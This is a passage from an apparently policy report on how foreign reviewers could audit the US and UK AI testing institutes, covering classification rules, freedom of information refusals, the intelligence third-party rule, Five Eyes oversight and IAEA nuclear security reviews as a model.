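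The rule also affects where a reviewer can sit. The American security rules for contractors, as published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, define access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". By that definition, a visitor in a room with secret test results on the screens has access even if she doesn't read them.

The foreign disclosure decision comes next, and it concerns countries more than people. For classified military information, the United States applies a National Disclosure Policy. It requires, among other things, that release be consistent with American foreign policy, that the recipient be able and willing to protect the information, and that the United States gain something worth at least as much as what it gives away. The last condition suits a radar sale much better than a review of CAISI, because the benefit of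 a review would be an outside opinion on the institute. Officials who don't want that opinion can easily decide it has no value.

Officials mark documents to record who may see them. American intelligence agencies add NOFORN, short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", to the classification level. Even a British official with her country's highest clearance may not see a document marked SECRET//NOFORN. REL TO, followed by a list of countries, permits release to the governments named. CAISI cannot remove NOFORN from a paragraph that the NSA wrote, so test results become harder to share once they include NSA material. Analysts who spoke to the Wall Street Journal thought CAISI's practice of sharing findings with outside researchers was unlikely to survive if security agencies took more control, according to Hindustan Times.

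Britain's nearest equivalent is UK EYES ONLY. British officials use it for especially sensitive information that they want only British nationals to see, and a security clearance does not give a foreigner access. Even if a record lacks this marking, AISI would have to ask the body that produced the information whether a visitor may read it. For a joint cyber test, that body could well be GCHQ.

### Whether a security agreement exists

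Besides the promises of protection and recognition, a security agreement sets out how the two countries' classification levels correspond. It doesn't oblige either country to share anything.

Britain and the United States have had a general agreement of this kind since 1961, and Britain and France signed theirs in 2008. A French civil servant with a French clearance therefore has a recognised way to see British SECRET material, provided Britain chooses to release it.

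Britain has a separate agreement with the European Union, concluded alongside their trade deal at the end of 2020, that covers classified information passed between the British government and EU institutions. It would apply to an official from the European Commission's AI Office who came to review AISI, but not to an official sent by the French government. Its table of equivalents shows how poorly classification systems match. British OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE corresponds to the EU's lowest level, but the next EU level up has no British counterpart because Britain abolished its CONFIDENTIAL level in 2014.

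Without an agreement, some governments can still arrange access for a single visit. But officials would have to negotiate how to protect the material, and someone senior would have to vouch for a state that has never promised to guard the host's secrets. This is harder with a mixed team. If five members come from countries with agreements and one does not, the host will either keep all classified files from the team or let five members read files they may not discuss with the sixth.

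Even a good agreement does not guarantee access to what a reviewer wants to see. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from AISI in September 2026, the two governments had had a security agreement for 65 years. The agreement did not help because the models were commercial products, not classified information.

### Nuclear weapons knowledge

Information usually becomes secret because an official decides that it should, but American law makes an exception for some nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. So is data on producing plutonium and enriched uranium and on using them to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it is created, even if it is created outside the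 government.

Suppose a tester asks a model about nuclear weapon design, and the model gives a correct answer that the government has never declassified. On a strict reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the answer is Restricted Data as soon as the model produces it, even if the model pieced it together from public sources. If the answer is wrong, an expert's corrections are almost as sensitive, because they reveal part of the right answer. The company's records of the conversation could also contain Restricted Data.

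It is unclear how far the government could enforce this against private people. In 1979 it obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then abandoned the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. Testers at a federal agency can take far fewer risks. They need people with the right clearance to write the questions and judge the answers, which helps to explain why the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories belong to CAISI's taskforce on national security tests.

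A foreign reviewer faces separate rules for nuclear information. eCFR's *§ 117.23 Supplement to this rule* sets additional requirements for contractors who handle Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act requires a specific agreement for cooperation before such data can be released abroad, so an ordinary security agreement isn't enough. Britain has had an agreement for cooperation since 1958, but its purpose is nuclear defence, and lawyers on both sides would need some persuading that it covered a review of a civilian AI institute. Some unclassified nuclear information is also restricted. Under eCFR's *§ 1017.19 Access limitations*, a designated official must grant access before a person may see "unclassified controlled nuclear information".

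Nuclear tests are therefore the part of CAISI's work that a foreign team is least likely to see. Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of Restricted Data, so a result about a pathogen or a nerve agent is classified only if an official decides to classify it.

### Trade secrets, contracts and privacy

Much of what a reviewer wants to see would stay closed even if every file were declassified, partly because companies' confidential information is also protected. The White House order of 2 June 2026 makes the government's access to the most capable models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", limits on use and protection for intellectual property. According to NIST, CAISI's evaluations include models that developers had not released at the time of the May 2026 announcement. Even the existence of such a model may be a trade secret, and a reviewer who read the file would learn what the company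 planned to sell next.

US federal employees cannot waive these protections. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for them to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. In Britain the main constraints are contracts and the general legal duty to respect confidences. In both countries the company can allow the disclosure by consenting to it.

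That is awkward in a review of developer capture, because the company whose influence is under examination may get to decide whether the reviewers see the evidence. A company that pressured the testers has more reason to refuse than one that behaved properly. But a refusal doesn't prove guilt, because developers also worry about leaks to competitors, with some grounds when a reviewer comes from a country with its own AI industry. An institute could avoid the problem by asking for consent at the start, through a clause in each access agreement that lets accredited reviewers read the file under a non-disclosure agreement. Neither institute has announced such a clause.

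The United States has two further rules that can restrict access to unclassified material by nationality. Agencies label some of this material "controlled unclassified information", a category that includes business secrets, and they can add a NOFORN marking to that too. Export law can treat showing certain technical data to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country.

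Privacy rules govern what a reviewer may learn about staff members' financial interests. Senior American officials file financial disclosure reports that anyone can request, so a reviewer could check whether CAISI's director holds shares in a developer. Lower-ranking employees, who probably include most of the testers who draft the findings, file confidential reports. To learn about their interests, a reviewer would need their permission or a summary from the institute's ethics officer.

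### Freedom of information, and the refused request

A reviewer who can't get records from the host might file a freedom of information request instead. Both countries accept requests from foreigners. But an American intelligence agency may not release records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to a foreign government or its representative, so a British official could send a request to CAISI but not to the NSA. Freedom of information law is also poorly suited to a confidential review, because a document released to one requester is in effect released to everybody, and officials have to judge it on that basis. They may properly refuse to release a record that they could show to a vetted visitor in a locked room.

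In Britain, AISI is part of a government department and falls under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Several exemptions matter to a reviewer:

- Section 23 covers information that GCHQ or another listed security body supplied, or that relates to one. Officials do not have to show that disclosure would do harm.
- Section 24 protects national security more generally, but officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure.
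- Section 35 covers the formulation of government policy, with the same weighing.
- Sections 41 and 43 cover information given in confidence and commercial interests. Only section 43 has a public interest test in the Act itself.

Under Section 23, AISI's choice of partners can affect whether information about a test is exempt from disclosure. If AISI runs a test alone, it can withhold the information only under the ordinary exemptions. Information about the same test may be exempt if GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre took part.

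The best evidence on American practice is Protect Democracy's lawsuit over the White House's testing framework. On 7 August 2026 the group sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), asking agencies to release any part of a document that they could separate from the secret parts (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that ONCD is an agency subject to FOIA and pointed out that ONCD had itself proposed FOIA regulations in March.

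The group asked the court for an injunction to stop the agencies from withholding unclassified records, as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports. It did not ask for classified material. A White House spokesperson said that the tests could involve classified information, but said of unclassified material, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

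In mid-September the group narrowed its request to four subjects: the text of the framework, the terms for companies joining a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the "trusted partners" who get early access to models, and the legal authority for these arrangements. ONCD answered on 30 October and released nothing. The Information saw the letter, but *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, gives the fullest account of its grounds and also describes the accompanying index of withheld documents. ONCD wrote for all the defendants, including the Commerce Department, which was represented by its export control bureau. It found 30 records totaling 60 pages and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release.

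The government relied on four FOIA exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 applies secrecy provisions in other federal statutes, as the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) explains. The statute in this case was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. Exemption 5 protects internal advice, and ONCD invoked it for presidential communications, deliberations and legal advice.

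| Withheld record | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|
| The framework itself, seven pages, dated 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, seven pages, dated 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, 46 pages in total | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government cited classification as a ground for withholding 29 of the 30 records, including the framework, although the June order describes only the benchmarking process as classified. The other record is the draft order, which ONCD cited as the record of the framework's legal authority. The government withheld it solely as internal advice.

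Bot Mutiny quotes ONCD as writing that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. That phrase matches neither the "exceptionally grave damage" of Top Secret nor the "serious damage" of Secret, so the level is unclear from it. It is also puzzling that the 28 messages had gone to private companies, mostly by email. If they were classified when ONCD sent them, the recipients should have held clearances and used approved systems. Officials may instead have classified them later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official takes part and considers each document individually. The index doesn't show which happened.

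ONCD said it withheld the partners' names partly because it had derived them from companies' confidential customer lists. Under its proposed rules, ONCD would tell a company when someone requested this kind of business information and let it object, according to a summary by PRIA (2026). Many federal agencies do the same, and the practice is reasonable for real trade secrets, but it would also let developers learn of and contest requests from people investigating influence.

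No court is known to have ruled on these grounds, so they remain the government's claims. Because they overlap, ONCD could still withhold the framework under Exemptions 3 and 5 even if a judge found that officials had classified it improperly. A foreign reviewer invited by the White House could read it without overturning any of these grounds, provided officials released the classified content to her government and chose to share the advice.

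### One review, three reviewers

The requests in the table below are hypothetical. The table assumes that the host institute has invited all three reviewers and wants to help, but that nobody higher up has granted special permission. Both officials hold Secret clearances from their own governments. The academic works for a university, lives abroad and visits either institute. The tests concern cyber-attacks, and the institute ran part of them with the NSA or GCHQ, which classified that part as Secret.

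| Record | British official reviewing CAISI | French official reviewing AISI | Academic from a state with no security agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter and budget | Does not stop; mostly public | Does not stop; mostly public | Does not stop; mostly public |
| Staff interests and job moves | Stops at privacy, except for senior officials' public reports | Stops at privacy, beyond published biographies | Stops at privacy, with the same exceptions |
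| Agreements with developers | Stops at commercial confidentiality until the company consents | Stops at commercial confidentiality until the company consents | Stops at commercial confidentiality until the company consents |
| Test plans | Classified part stops at foreign disclosure | Classified part stops at foreign disclosure | Classified part stops at clearance |
| Test results | Classified part stops at foreign disclosure, for good if marked NOFORN | Classified part stops at foreign disclosure, for good if marked UK EYES ONLY | Classified part stops at clearance |
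| Drafts with developers' comments | Stops at commercial confidentiality, then at foreign disclosure for secret passages | Stops at commercial confidentiality, then at foreign disclosure for secret passages | Stops at commercial confidentiality, then at clearance for secret passages |
| Decisions to publish or withhold | Stops at the protection of internal advice | Stops at the protection of internal advice | Stops at the protection of internal advice |
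| Advice to ministers or the White House | Stops at the protection of internal advice, then at foreign disclosure if classified | Stops at the protection of internal advice, then at foreign disclosure if classified | Stops at the protection of internal advice, then at clearance if classified |

"For good" means as long as the marking stays in place, and the body that applied the marking can remove it. In both test rows, sharing the unclassified part would still require the developer's consent wherever it contained trade secrets.

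The reviewer's nationality matters less than the subject of this report might suggest. It matters for the classified parts of tests, drafts and advice, where the two officials' requests could be approved but the academic's could not. In the rows on staff interests, developers' agreements and publication decisions, all three reviewers are blocked at the same point for the same reason. Those rows include several of the records that a reviewer looking for capture would most want to see.

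Unlike the British official, the academic does not represent a government, so he is not barred on that ground from receiving an American limited access authorization. He would still need a skill that no available American citizen could supply, and he could see only what the United States would release to his home country. With no security agreement in place, he could probably see only the unclassified pages, which he could have requested without the authorization.

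## Information that belongs to another government

A government that wants to help a review can lift most of the restrictions described so far, or ask a developer to lift them, but it needs another government's permission to share information which that government supplied. This requirement is called originator control, or the third-party rule. The supplying government may refuse for reasons unrelated to the review.

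### How the rule works and why services keep it

Suppose the United States sends Britain a secret report on how well an AI model writes attack code, marked for release to Britain alone. British officials store it under their own rules and use it for the agreed purpose. A Canadian expert on a review team then asks to see it. She holds a high clearance, her country is a close ally of both governments, and the British officials would like to say yes, but they must first ask the United States for permission. If American officials refuse, or don't reply before her visit ends, she can't read the report.

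The rule also applies to information copied from one document into another. If a British analyst copies two American paragraphs into her own assessment, Britain needs American consent before it shows those paragraphs to a Canadian reviewer. After years of close cooperation, a British file may contain American material in dozens of places, and someone has to find it all before officials know which passages need American consent.

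Intelligence services have good reasons to forbid partners from passing on their information without permission. The supplier usually knows which details are dangerous, and the recipient often doesn't. British officials may see no harm in repeating a remark from a meeting of four people, unaware that doing so could expose an American informant who was there. Uncontrolled sharing can also mislead analysts. If Britain passed an American report to France, and France sent it back to Washington in its own words, American analysts might mistake it for independent confirmation. Most importantly, a service that can't trust its partners to keep its information secret will send them less. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (2017), in *Surveillance by intelligence services*, called the rule a core element of the trust on which intelligence cooperation rests.

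The same report found that services use the rule to withhold anything about international cooperation from the inspectors, judges and committees that check whether the services obey the law. If the rule applies to these oversight bodies, a service can keep them from reviewing part of its conduct simply by working with a foreign partner.

### An American veto over a European audit

The clearest documented example comes from the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, an agreement under which the European Union sends financial messaging data to the US Treasury to help it trace terrorist funds. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each American request meets the agreement's conditions. A supervisory body of national data protection authorities audited those checks in November 2011 and finished its report in March 2012. The European Parliament received a public summary but not the report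 itself.

After Europol refused to publish the full report, a member of the European Parliament complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who investigates complaints against EU bodies. O'Reilly had to read the report to judge whether the refusal was justified, and the law governing her office entitled her to do so. Europol agreed security arrangements for her staff's visit, but then told her that it needed American permission, because the European Commission and the United States had set "technical modalities" for carrying out the agreement. These barred Europol from sharing any information from the US Treasury without the Treasury's written authorisation.

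The United States refused, saying that the supervisory body had written a classified report without American knowledge or consent and had then circulated a public summary without permission from "the information owner", the Treasury. It argued that further sharing might damage the trust that such exchanges need. O'Reilly met the American ambassador to the EU, but the United States still refused. She closed the case on 2 September 2014 without deciding whether Europol had been right to withhold the report.

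From Washington's point of view, a European body had already broken the terms once. That is a decent argument for stricter handling, but a much weaker one for refusing O'Reilly, whose staff had an enforceable duty of confidentiality and would not have released the report to anyone. One EU body had written the report about another's work, and it concerned the data of people living in the EU. The United States could still block the inspection because the report contained American information.

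O'Reilly credited Europol with doing its utmost to persuade the Americans. She criticised the Commission for agreeing to terms that neither the Council of the EU nor the Parliament had approved, though she conceded that it arguably had the legal power to do so. In January 2015 a Commission official defended the arrangement, saying that the Americans had a right to refuse access because of some of the classified data in the report, according to EUobserver. The Commission also wrote to O'Reilly that the originator's consent was among the most important principles of EU security. In her reply, *The Ombudsman's response to the Commission's letter* (European Ombudsman, 2015), she accepted that consent mattered when deciding whether to publish a document. Her complaint was about inspecting one in confidence, which she said the Commission's letter had not addressed.

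Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch member of Parliament behind the complaint, told EUobserver that the report contained no intelligence or operational information. If so, the veto protected very little. But Europol had refused to give her the report, so it's unclear how she could have known. The one independent official who tried to check was unable to do so.

The American complaint about the original audit matters as much as the veto for a team reviewing an AI institute. Although the auditors had written the report themselves, the Treasury claimed a say over who could read it and over the summary. A team that uses American test results in a report on AISI could face the same claim.

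### Whether an overseer is a third party

The obvious remedy is to stop treating a country's own overseer as a third party. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended this in 2015. Its *Democratic and effective oversight of national security services* advised member states to ensure that the third-party rule does not restrict overseers' access to information, and warned that foreign bodies that share information would otherwise have "an effective veto" over democratic oversight. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said the same year that the rule "should not apply to the oversight body", as quoted in a footnote in the published text of *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a European Court of Human Rights case about British surveillance.

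The nearest thing to a reply on the services' behalf came from one of the outside parties that intervened in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. It argued that safeguards for shared intelligence had to respect the third-party rule, because states might otherwise refuse to hand information over. Some countries have in effect tested that prediction. The EU agency's chapter *Oversight of international intelligence cooperation* reports that Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden do not regard their oversight bodies as third parties. Overseers there accept that services must exchange information regularly, and in return they get full access to it.

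Belgian and Dutch services were still exchanging data with foreign partners in 2018, when such exchanges were growing across Europe. The prediction therefore looks too pessimistic as a general claim. It could still be right about the most sensitive material, because a partner that holds back its best reports has no reason to announce it.

In Germany, the G 10 Commission oversees the surveillance of communications. The EU agency reports in the same chapter that even a member of the commission was unsure how far the rule limited its review of data transfers, since the law it works under mentions no such limit.

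The argument for not treating an overseer as a third party does little to help a foreign reviewer. It assumes that the overseer belongs to the state whose service she checks, has a duty under that state's law, and faces a penalty if she leaks. A Canadian visiting AISI is a third party on any definition. The Council of Europe's recommendation would support giving a British overseer access to American files at AISI, but not giving the Canadian access.

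### What five overseers could not tell each other

Overseers from different countries struggle to compare findings even when no government vetoes anything. The bodies that oversee the intelligence services of Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland found this out when each investigated, at roughly the same time, how its own country's services exchanged data on foreign terrorist fighters, people who had travelled abroad to join groups such as ISIS. Their paper *Strengthening oversight of international data exchange between intelligence and security services* (2018) describes the project and its limits.

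The overseers met regularly and compared methods of investigation, interpretations of the law, practical problems, findings and conclusions, but they exchanged no classified information. They could still learn a lot about one another's powers. According to the statement, all five could examine the agreements between services and check the quality of individual exchanges, such as whether a message carried a date and limits on its further use. The Belgian and Swiss bodies also had express authority to judge whether an exchange had been effective. The overseers wrote that learning such things from one another built trust and improved their understanding of each other's legal systems.

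The five oversight bodies ran into limits when they examined the exchanges themselves. If the Norwegian service sends a name to the Danish service, the Norwegian overseer can check whether Norway collected and sent it lawfully, and the Danish overseer can check what Denmark did with it. Neither sees the whole exchange, and they can tell each other only what is already public. There may be no problem if both do thorough work, but neither can find out whether the other has. The five bodies called the resulting danger an "oversight gap".

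Several times the overseers could not discuss things they all already knew, such as the contents of agreements between their services. Information that was public in one country could be confidential in another. They attributed these difficulties to national secrecy rules and the lack of any explicit legal basis for sharing data with a foreign overseer, rather than to the third-party rule. Abolishing that rule alone would therefore not have let them speak freely.

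The five bodies asked that overseers at least be able to discuss the specific agreements between the services they oversee. As a further step, they asked that overseers be able to share information the services had already exchanged. The second request is well reasoned, because if Norway has already given Denmark a name, telling the Danish overseer about it reveals nothing new to the Danish state. The five bodies expected oversight to remain national and did not want to set aside all national secrecy.

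Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the use of surveillance powers, welcomed the project and promised to contribute, according to IPCO's *Strengthening oversight* (2018). In March 2019 the UN's expert on privacy, Joseph Cannataci, told the Human Rights Council that existing law sometimes prevented overseers in two states from even consulting each other, according to Scoop's *States must bridge privacy gap in intelligence sharing* (2019).

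The second request would suit AI institutes well. If CAISI has already sent AISI a test result, American and British auditors could discuss it without revealing it to a government that doesn't already have it. A Kenyan auditor would gain nothing from this, because her government was not part of the exchange.

### The Five Eyes council

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States share more intelligence than most allies do, in a partnership called the Five Eyes. Their overseers have a standing council, which ought to be the most favourable setting for foreign overseers to exchange secrets. Each of its members works inside its own government's secrecy system, and their delegates must hold security clearances. The members, as listed in IGIS New Zealand's *Who we cooperate with*, are:

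- Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security;
- Canada's Intelligence Commissioner and its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency;
- New Zealand's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security and its Commissioner of Intelligence Warrants;
- Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office;
- the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community in the United States.

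The original charter of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (2024) called for members to meet in person at least once a year and over secure links every quarter. Members could exchange views, compare methods and explore where the rules allowed them to cooperate on reviews or share results. The charter was not legally binding, and any member could leave at any time by giving notice.

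Under its clause on sharing, agreements between intelligence agencies might limit what their overseers could tell one another. If two agencies agreed not to disclose the details of a joint operation, that agreement could also stop their overseers from discussing it with each other. The delegates' security clearances did not solve this problem.

The US Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community ran the council's secretariat from the start and still did at the November 2024 meeting in Canberra and Sydney, according to the office's *2024 Annual Meeting of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2025). In October 2025 the members met in London and agreed a revised charter, now in force, under which the secretariat rotates. In its summary of the meeting, the council mentions this and changes to the charter's structure, but no new power to exchange files. The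 British and Australian overseers presented a joint case study on the law governing the sharing of information overseas, and members compared how they oversee the intelligence agencies' own use of AI. Members were still looking for ways to make oversight "more collaborative". The council planned its next annual meeting for Wellington in December 2026.

One member has trouble getting information even from agencies in its own country. Christopher Fox, the American inspector general, has a legal right of direct access to intelligence records, whatever their classification. But in *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) told a congressional committee that agencies used "delay, deter, deny" tactics against his office. In one case, he had 14 days to judge an urgent complaint about an agency. He asked that agency's inspector general for any related reviews, and the office replied that it knew of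 no relevant documents, though it had opened a review of the matter eight days earlier.

Fox was asking Congress for more powers, so he had a reason to choose damaging examples. His office had made a similar complaint in calmer language a month earlier. The *Semiannual Report* (2026) of the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community attributes delays partly to technology. The office cannot search most agencies' systems itself, so it often relies on staff who may be close to the people under investigation or even work for them. Neither document concerns foreign information, but a foreign reviewer at an AI institute would also depend on its staff to find files for her, and she would have no statute to back her up.

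### Agreements between AI institutes

AI institutes also exchange information, though much less formally. In September 2025 CAISI announced that its research and evaluations had led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve the security of their systems. It did this work in partnership with AISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). That month the two governments also promised to develop the partnership further and exchange staff, Transformer reported.

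NIST's announcement does not specify who controls the resulting files. With joint work, it isn't even obvious who the originator is. Suppose a British tester and an American tester, working over a video call, find a way past a model's safeguards. A cautious official in either country would treat the finding as belonging to both governments, and either government could then refuse to let a visitor see it.

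Britain needs formal American consent to pass on a classified result, but much of what CAISI sends to AISI probably falls outside that requirement because CAISI's evaluations are officially unclassified. CAISI may still share an unclassified result on condition that AISI keeps it private. British freedom of information law exempts confidential information from another state, but officials must weigh the public interest in releasing it. Such a condition is easier to lift than the restriction on classified results, because a CAISI official could in principle do it by email.

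The United States applies a stricter rule to information it receives from foreign governments. Its order on classification lists such information among the subjects that officials may classify, and presumes that unauthorised disclosure of it damages national security. An AISI result that Britain never classified could therefore become classified in Washington if AISI sent it in confidence.

On 25 May 2026, ministers in Canberra signed a newer agreement, a memorandum between Britain's AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute. The institutes will share research findings, good practice in testing, and information on what advanced models can do, including in cyber-attacks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* also mentions staff exchanges but gives no rule on passing shared information to anyone else. An Australian on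 exchange at AISI would still be a third party to any file that the US had released only to Britain.

Exchanges could also affect the independence of a review. The CIPS commentary *5 Myths About the Five Eyes* (2026) argues that shared workplaces create loyalties across borders that do not always match political leaders' priorities. It also counts the claim of strict oversight among the myths. If similar loyalties form between AI institutes, a former exchange worker would be a well-informed reviewer of AISI, but perhaps a lenient one.

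AISI also works with other countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the network of AI safety institutes. More partners can mean more originators. Suppose five institutes contribute confidential results to one test. An institute that wants to show a reviewer the whole file then needs consent from the other four governments. If each had an 80% chance of agreeing and decided independently, all four would agree only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). In practice governments may influence one another's decisions, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but any one refusal would keep part of the file closed. However, the government describes what AISI shares through the network as best practice, and most advice on how to run a test needs nobody's consent.

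### A review of AISI with American files in it

Suppose the imaginary team from Canada, Japan and Kenya includes among its four models an American one that AISI and CAISI tested together. AISI tested the safeguards, CAISI later repeated some of those tests, and the NSA supplied a secret annex on cyber-attacks. In its first draft, AISI reported that its testers had got past the safeguards in 9 of 20 attempts. The developer objected, and the figure is not in the final report.

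When the team asks why, a British tester explains that the developer had repaired the safeguards and that CAISI, testing the repaired version, got past them only once in 20 attempts. She says the old figure was out of date and that an unclassified email from CAISI, with the new results attached, proves it. If the email supports her, the change was probably an honest correction, although a fuller report would have given both figures. If CAISI used a much weaker attack in its repeat test, the developer got an embarrassing figure removed on thin evidence.

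| Document | Who must agree before the team reads it |
|---|---|
| AISI's test plan and first draft | AISI, and the developer for any trade secrets |
| The developer's objection | AISI and the developer |
| CAISI's email with the repeat test | CAISI, and the developer for any trade secrets |
| The NSA's secret annex | The US government, which would decide separately for each of the three countries |
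| The final report, in a full version that quotes the annex | AISI for its own text, and the US government for the quotations |

The annex is the hardest document to obtain and the least useful, because it concerns cyber-attacks rather than the missing figure. AISI could properly leave it out under the need-to-know rule. The unclassified email would settle the matter.

AISI asks CAISI for permission to show the email. CAISI consults the developer, because the attachment describes how the repaired safeguard works, and perhaps also the White House, which reportedly told it in June 2026 to stop publishing assessments. The Americans have little to gain from agreeing. The email might show that CAISI had accepted a weak test, so CAISI could be accused of developer capture on the basis of evidence it controls. The visit lasts two weeks, so CAISI can block the request by not answering in time.

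The team can still learn something from the British part of the file. If AISI removed the figure before CAISI's email arrived, the tester's explanation is wrong, whatever the email contains. The team should also ask to see any request for consent that AISI sent to CAISI. O'Reilly gave Europol credit for showing that it had pressed the Americans for consent. AISI would deserve less credit if it never sent a request or sent it only on the last afternoon.

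If CAISI agrees, the team should also settle, before opening the email, whether the United States may approve or veto passages of the final report that draw on it. The dispute over the Europol audit began because nobody had obtained American consent before writing that report.

Institutes can obtain consent more easily when they first exchange a result, before anyone has an awkward finding to protect. O'Reilly suggested that future agreements like the one on bank data should guarantee scrutiny by EU control bodies. An agreement between AI institutes could likewise let accredited reviewers read shared results in confidence. Australia might accept such a clause more readily than the United States, which in September 2026 was asking companies to keep new models from AISI. Without such a clause, AISI could keep its partners' contributions in separate annexes, so that a US refusal would not prevent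 reviewers from reading the British material.

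## How nuclear security reviews handle secrets

Since 1996 governments have let foreign experts examine how they guard nuclear material. The experts work through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up in 1995 after a series of nuclear smuggling cases. They review the laws, guards, fences and computers that protect plutonium from theft and reactors from sabotage, so much of what they learn would also interest a criminal. The main safeguard is that the host government and the IAEA agree before the team travels on what it will examine, who will be on it and who will control the report.

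The rules are in the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), which replaced a 1999 edition and were still offered on the agency's website in August 2025. Review teams compare a country's practice with the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection, which are changing sooner than the guidelines. A review that began in 2019 led to a decision in 2024 to revise the recommendations, partly to cover cyber security and new technologies, according to NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025).

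### The invitation and the team

A mission begins only when a government formally asks for one. The host and the agency then agree which of five modules it will cover: the national system for protecting nuclear material, individual facilities, transport, radioactive sources such as those used in hospitals, and computer security. A sixth module, on accounting for nuclear material, was still in development in May 2025. Because the host can leave modules out, it can prevent the team from reviewing a weak area. It can also widen the scope as it gains confidence. Switzerland added radioactive sources when it invited a team back to follow up its 2018 mission, and the follow-up was its first review to cover all five modules, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

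The IAEA chooses a team leader with the host's consent and proposes experts from other member states. The host receives each expert's personal details, and the agency sends an official invitation only after the host approves. The host can therefore reject anyone it suspects of working for a foreign intelligence service or merely expects to be difficult.

Once the host has approved the team, it must treat every member as equally trustworthy. At CAISI and AISI, by contrast, a reviewer's access to classified files depends on her nationality or on her government's agreements with the host. A team's mix of nationalities can be politically awkward. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a mission to Bangladesh in late 2025 had a British leader and included both a Russian and an American expert. Under the IPPAS rule, the members could discuss everything the host had shown the team.

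With equal trust, however, a mixed team may see less than its most trusted member would have seen alone. A host willing to show a document to the American but not to the Russian must show it to both or to neither, and a cautious official will choose neither. This loss of access is probably acceptable in a review of an AI institute, because most of the records that bear on developers' influence are not military secrets. A team would also find it hard to write a joint report if only some of its members had seen the documents.

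### Two weeks in the country

Three to four months before the mission, the team leader and the IAEA's technical officer visit the host. They agree with the host on which sites the team will see, whom it will interview and how it will protect its notes. At least a month before the mission, the host sends laws, organisation charts and other non-confidential documents in English, but it shares sensitive papers only after the team has arrived.

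The host government decides which sensitive documents to show reviewers. The IAEA encourages it to share generously so that the team can do a more thorough job, but the guidelines do not give reviewers a security clearance or a right of access. Team members from outside the agency sign the IAEA's confidentiality undertaking, and the host may also ask them to sign its own declaration.

The team reads documents, interviews officials and site staff, and watches security measures in use. The IAEA considers the interviews "possibly the most important part" of a mission and tells reviewers not to run them as interrogations. Each expert writes technical notes, which the rest of the team reviews, and the team meets every working day to compare findings. The host's secrecy rules apply to the notes. Before the team leaves the country, the technical officer collects all the sensitive material and destroys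 or returns it.

The reviewers therefore leave with their conclusions but without much of the evidence. In a nuclear mission this is a modest loss, since the next team can still inspect a weak door. But a dispute over whether AISI softened a finding could depend on a few words in an old draft. If the reviewers had destroyed their notes and AISI later claimed they had misread the draft, they would have only their memories to rely on. AISI could instead keep a sealed copy of the disputed pages in its own safe, which would protect the secrets equally well.

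The team sorts its findings into recommendations, suggestions and good practices. A recommendation is advice to improve something, based on a treaty or the agency's main security guidance. A suggestion is based on more detailed guidance or on good practice elsewhere. A "good practice" is something the host does well enough for other countries to copy.

Officials from the host country comment on the report twice. They first discuss a working draft with the team to clear up misunderstandings and "to consider the wording from a presentational standpoint". At the exit meeting, the team leader gives them a revised draft, and they have four weeks to send comments. The technical officer then finishes the report in consultation with the team leader, so the host does not decide the final wording.

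Even so, discussing wording with AISI would be delicate in a review of developer capture. The reviewers would be investigating whether companies persuade AISI to soften its language, and the discussion would give AISI a chance to persuade them to soften their own. They could reduce this risk by keeping both drafts and recording the reason for each change, as they would hope AISI does in its own files.

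| Stage | Usual timing under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| Preparatory meeting in the host country | Three to four months before the mission |
| Host sends non-confidential documents | At least one month before the mission |
| Mission | Ten working days |
| Host's comments on the draft | Within four weeks of the exit meeting |
| Whole process, from request to final report | Nine to twelve months |
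| Follow-up mission, if the host asks for one | Three to five years after the first |

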